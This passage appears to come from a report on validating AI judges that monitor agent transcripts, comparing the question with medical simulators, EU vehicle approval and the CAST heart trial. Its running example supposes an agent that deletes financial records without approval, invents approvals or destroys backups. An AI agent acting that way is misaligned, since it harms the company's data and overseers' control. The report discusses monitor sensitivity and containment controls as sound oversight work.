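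Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that the 2008 version took the variation between its simulated patients from data on adults without diabetes. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the 2008 version also underestimated low blood sugar, which would make an algorithm look safer than it was. The simulator's developers submitted a corrected version to the FDA in 2013. If the FDA had accepted the 2008 simulator in place of human trials too, the error could have gone unnoticed until patients were using the algorithms at home.

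### Simulated driving alongside real driving

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, such as shuttles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to stage on a track or a real road. But simulation "shall not be a substitute for physical tests" on the regulation's list. For every approval, the authority must carry out or witness each listed test relevant to the vehicle, such as avoiding a pedestrian who crosses the lane at 5 km/h.

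A manufacturer still has to show that its simulation is credible. How much it must show depends on the consequences for human safety and on how much the simulated results influence the vehicle, which are essentially the two factors in the FDA's model risk matrix. The manufacturer compares the simulation with physical tests, justifies how large a difference it will tolerate, and adds safety margins to cover the remaining uncertainty. After approval, it must report serious crashes without delay and show every year that the vehicles' record on the road is consistent with the original assessment.

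In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added test scenarios for automated parking, as a step towards lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. It left the rules on simulation unchanged. The EU is less strict about simpler questions, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) lists requirements for which manufacturers may use virtual testing, including the dimensions of steps and handholds. A car's design is enough to calculate the height of a step, but not to predict how the car will respond to a child behind a parked van.

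### The CAST heart trial

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to prevent deaths. The extra beats served as a surrogate measure, which researchers use in place of the outcome that matters.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson et al., 1991) reported on 1,498 patients whose extra heartbeats had responded to one of two drugs in a preliminary phase. The researchers then randomly assigned each patient to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

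The doctors had counted the extra heartbeats correctly, and better recordings would only have made them more confident in the drugs. Observing patients had shown a link between extra beats and death, but not that suppressing the beats with a drug would save lives, so only a trial that counted deaths could reveal the harm.

An accurate AI judge could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose the developer trains its agent to ask for approval before every deletion, and the judge correctly reports that violations have fallen from 1.2% of sessions to 0.2%. Managers now receive fifty requests a day and approve them without reading them, so the company loses more records than before. Comparing the judge's verdicts with those of engineers would not reveal the losses, because the engineers would agree that the agent had followed the rule.

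### What separates the successes from the failure

None of these documents gives a general rule for when computation can replace a test. The conditions in this table are inferences from comparing the cases:

| Condition | ICH M7 | Diabetes simulator | Heart drugs before CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence predicts the result of the test it replaces | Yes | Partly: it predicts effects in people, which animal trials also try to do | No: doctors counted heartbeats and inferred deaths |
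| Researchers checked it in the conditions where people would rely on it | Yes, on chemicals with known test results | Partly: it was weaker for low blood sugar | No: nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives |
| A later test would reveal a mistake | Only if somebody runs the Ames test | Yes, the trial in people | Not until CAST |

ICH M7 is weakest on the last condition, because a slightly higher cancer risk would probably never show up in patients' records. Regulators rely instead on the low dose and on scientists' good understanding of which chemical structures react with DNA. AI judges have no such theory behind them, so a developer that relies on them needs a later check more than a drug company does.

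The EU's vehicle rules meet the last condition by keeping the physical tests and adding reports on how vehicles perform on the road. They are therefore a precedent for using simulation alongside direct testing, not in place of it.

### Five uses of model-generated evidence

What the developer must show first depends on how it will use the evidence:

| Use | What sources call for | Further conditions (inference) |
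|---|---|---|
| Screening: choosing what people examine | Further assessment of cases outside the model's range (FDA) | People also grade a random sample of what the model set aside |
| Finding failures | A real example of the failure, but not an accurate rate (Chouldechova and colleagues) | A person confirms each failure and repeats the session |
| Ranking systems | A score that responds to a known difference, depends mainly on the target and is stable (Gautam and colleagues) | The known difference is about as small as the one in dispute, and the judge is equally accurate on both systems |
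| Supporting direct tests | Agreement with physical tests, and safety margins for the uncertainty (European Commission) | The direct tests would still give a usable answer without the model |
| Replacing direct tests | A defined result to predict, clear limits, two different methods, and a real test that overrules them (FDA) | A margin fixed in advance, enough real failures of each kind, and a link to the harm that holds for the new system |

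The developer should not conclude anything from a search that finds no failures unless it has also shown that the search would have found any that existed. If nobody examines what the model set aside, screening has replaced direct testing without meeting any of the conditions in the last row, even though it seems safe.

When evaluators rank systems, Gautam and colleagues want them to report the difference between two systems with its uncertainty, the rate of the most severe failures, and the judge and auditor they used. Changing any part of the set-up makes it a new instrument, whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones.

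Using the judge to support the engineers' sample is safer than using it to replace the sample. A faulty judge can change the release decision if it replaces the sample. If it only narrows the range that the sample gives, and the calculation uses the engineers' labels to correct the judge, the developer loses only the extra precision.

### Non-inferiority to human graders

A drug company can run a non-inferiority trial to show that a tablet works about as well as an injection. Before the trial, it sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss of effect, and it must then show that the true loss is smaller. The EU's vehicle rules similarly require a manufacturer to show that its system does not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

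To apply this to the judge, the developer could collect 450 real violations that a panel of experts has confirmed and compare how many the judge and an ordinary engineer catch. Suppose the developer will accept a judge that catches up to five percentage points fewer. The results are:

| | Judge catches it | Judge misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer catches it | 356 | 49 |
| Engineer misses it | 40 | 5 |

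The engineer catches 405 (90%) and the judge 396 (88%), a difference of two points. Allowing for chance, the judge could be as much as 5.4 points worse, so it narrowly fails. The difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the judge performed as well as the engineer. With only 30 violations, even a much worse judge might not have differed significantly from the engineer.

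The test would need to include about 450 violations to give even a judge exactly as good as the engineer an 80% chance of passing. If 1.2% of sessions contain a violation, people would have to read around 37,000 sessions to find that many. A margin of ten points would require only about 110 violations, so a developer has a reason to choose a wide margin. The developer should therefore justify its margin before seeing any results, based on the harm that the additional missed violations could cause.

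The comparison also depends on how well the engineers perform. If they catch only 60% of violations in very long sessions, a judge that catches 58% may be non-inferior but still too poor for a release decision. The developer therefore needs to set a minimum sensitivity as well as a margin. It should also compare each new judge with people rather than with the previous judge. If each replacement can be five points worse than the last, four replacements can lower sensitivity by 20 points without any of them failing the comparison.

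### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a test for this purpose in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It asks whether a model would be a better choice than one of the human annotators, the people who label the data, and does not need a separate set of correct answers. With three engineers, it works like this:

1. All three engineers and the judge grade the same transcripts.
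2. Leave out one engineer. On each transcript, check whether the judge or that engineer agrees better with the other two. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Calculate the judge's success rate and the engineer's. Add a bonus, ε, to the judge's rate because it is cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.
4. Test whether the judge's rate plus the bonus is significantly higher than the engineer's rate.
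5. Repeat this for the other two engineers, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the engineers.

The test suits tasks where people often disagree and no single answer is correct. It also accounts for differences between annotators, which an average agreement rate can hide.

In its ordinary form, the test is unsuitable for rare failures. Suppose the engineers grade 100 random transcripts, agree on all of them, and find one violation. A program that marks every transcript as violation-free would tie with each engineer on 99 and lose on one. Its success rate would be 99% against 100%, so with a bonus of 0.1 or 0.2 it would easily pass the test, and the developer would have replaced its engineers with a program that never detects a violation.

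Using only transcripts with violations solves that problem, but a bonus of 0.2 is then too large. If the other engineers label these transcripts correctly, the difference in success rates equals the difference in sensitivity. With enough transcripts, a judge would pass even if its sensitivity were nearly 20 percentage points lower than an engineer's. That might be reasonable for labelling film reviews, but not for deciding whether an agent may handle financial records. The developer should use a much smaller bonus and test for false alarms separately on acceptable sessions.

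### How many real failures the judge must catch

A simpler test ignores the engineers' performance and sets a minimum sensitivity. If the judge's true sensitivity were 90%, it would catch 29 independent failures in a row only 4.7% of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. Catching all 29 therefore supports a sensitivity of at least 90% at 95% confidence. With 28 failures the chance would be 5.2%, which is just too high. The same calculation gives 299 failures for a sensitivity of 99%:

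| Sensitivity to support | Failures needed with no miss | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Good judges can fail this test. A judge with a true sensitivity of 95% would catch all 29 failures only about 23% of the time. The developer may want to plan for a larger sample and allow some misses, but it has to fix the sample size and the number of allowed misses in advance. If it keeps adding failures until the judge catches 29 in a row, almost any judge will eventually pass.

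The failures must also come from a source other than the judge's own flags, or the judge will catch all of them regardless of its true sensitivity. The developer needs to set a limit on false alarms as well, because a judge that flags every session would otherwise pass the test.

These numbers apply to one kind of failure. If 25 of the 29 involve deleted files and four involve invented approvals, the result is very little evidence of how well the judge catches invented approvals. A judge that caught only half of those would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

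At a violation rate of 1.2%, people would have to read about 2,400 random sessions to find 29 violations and about 25,000 to find 299. For an action that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, they would have to read about 290,000 to find 29 cases and about three million to find 299.

### Planted failures when real ones are scarce

The developer can plant failures in copies of real transcripts to get the numbers it needs. The judge's result then applies to planted failures, and the developer has to show that these are about as hard to detect as real ones.

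Evaluators can check whether planted violations are as hard to catch as real ones by testing the judge on both. If it catches 297 of 300 planted violations but only 24 of 30 real ones, the planted ones are too easy, since a judge that misses 1% would almost never miss six out of 30. Evaluators can also mix planted and real violations and ask engineers which are which. If the engineers can tell, the judge may be reacting to the same clues.

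The variety of planted failures matters as much as their number. Suppose a developer writes ten violations and makes 30 versions of each. If the judge's results on versions of the same violation have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 planted failures provide only about as much evidence as 31 independent ones. Catching all of them would support a sensitivity of about 90%, not the 99% that 300 independent failures would support.

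The best material for planted failures probably comes from real incidents, such as violations by earlier agents or complaints from customers. Somebody who has not read the judge's rubric should adapt these incidents to the new agent, because the rubric's author will tend to plant the violations that the rubric describes. If a disaster has never happened, the developer has no real example to adapt. Planted failures are still the only option, but the result depends on how well somebody imagined the disaster.

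### Whether severe risks always need direct tests

One view is that no simulation should decide a question when lives or a company's survival depend on the answer. The EU takes roughly this position on automated vehicles. The diabetes simulator's error is evidence for this view, because the simulator was wrong about the most dangerous condition. Running it more times would not have revealed the problem.

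But a required direct test may not be able to measure a severe risk. The EU's lane-keeping test need only last five minutes, so it provides almost no information about a crash that happens once in ten million kilometres. The test is useful because it can expose a vehicle that fails at a basic task or a simulation that is badly wrong. A month-long office trial of the agent would have similar value, even if a disaster was unlikely during the trial.

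Some direct tests are impossible or unethical. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes simulated tests of lost sensor data, large calibration errors and meals that the patient forgot to announce. Researchers could not safely put patients through all of these. Some argue that regulators have to accept simulation in such cases. Being unable to test directly is a good reason to run a simulation, but it doesn't make the simulation more accurate. The developer can say that it found no failure under the simulated conditions, and it can often test the safeguards directly even when it cannot test the disaster.

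A third position is that a mixed design is enough, with a model grading every session and people checking a random sample. The size of that sample depends on how many missed failures the developer can tolerate. These figures assume that people find none in the sessions that the judge passed, and that each session takes 20 minutes to read:

| Highest tolerable rate of missed failures | Sessions to read | Hours of reading |
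|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10,000 |

A mixed design is therefore practical, and usually the best choice, for failures that customers could tolerate once in a thousand sessions. For failures they could tolerate only once in 10,000 sessions, the human check would take one person about five years. A developer who reads only 300 sessions can truthfully call the design "human-validated", but the check provides almost no evidence about the rare failure.

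### The release decision in the running case

The developer should decide separately for each kind of forbidden action. As a low-stakes example, suppose the operator forbids the agent to promise colleagues a delivery date without a manager's approval. A violation leads to an apology and a new date, and the company will tolerate it in up to 2% of sessions. A judge is useful here because no program can reliably tell whether a message amounts to a promise.

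The judge catches 45 of 46 violations that engineers found independently, which supports assuming a sensitivity of 90%. In 4,000 new sessions it flags 40, and engineers confirm 32 of them. Even if the judge misses one violation in ten and the sample contains somewhat fewer violations than expected, the true violation rate is unlikely to be above about 1.2%. As far as this rule is concerned, the developer can release the agent without anyone reading the other 3,960 sessions.

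The judge saves work only if the developer uses it for several releases. Reading 40 transcripts takes about 13 hours, compared with more than 1,300 hours for all 4,000. But at a violation rate of about 1%, engineers would have had to read around 4,600 random sessions to find the 46 violations, which would have taken more than 1,500 hours. Each release also needs a smaller check in case the new agent breaks the rule in new ways.

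Deleting financial records without written approval is more serious, though the company can restore them from a backup. A file comparison will find the deletions without a judge. If it finds them in 120 of the 4,000 sessions, engineers can read all 120 in about 40 hours and decide whether each approval was valid. Direct testing takes so little work here that there is no good reason to replace it. If the agent still deletes records without approval in 1.2% of sessions, customers running a million sessions a month would see 12,000 such deletions a month, and the developer should not release the agent with permission to delete records.

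At the catastrophic end, the agent destroys the records and the backups, and the company cannot recover. Suppose customers would accept this no more than once in a million sessions. Even with a perfect judge and realistic scenarios, the developer would need about three million sessions without a failure to show that the rate is this low. The developer also has no real cases to test the judge on, and a forecast from smaller failures would be unvalidated. Model-generated evidence can still reveal ways the disaster might happen, but it cannot show that the disaster is rare enough.

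The developer should therefore change the product so that the decision depends on something it can test. It can remove the agent's access to the backups and have separate software block any deletion of financial records until a named person approves it. Engineers can try to get past these controls, while simulated attackers look for routes the engineers missed. The engineers can also delete records on test machines and restore them from the backups. If the controls hold, the developer can release the agent, with restricted permissions, to customers whose backups the agent cannot reach. The developer should not offer it to a company that keeps its only backup on the same server, however many clean sessions the agent has run.
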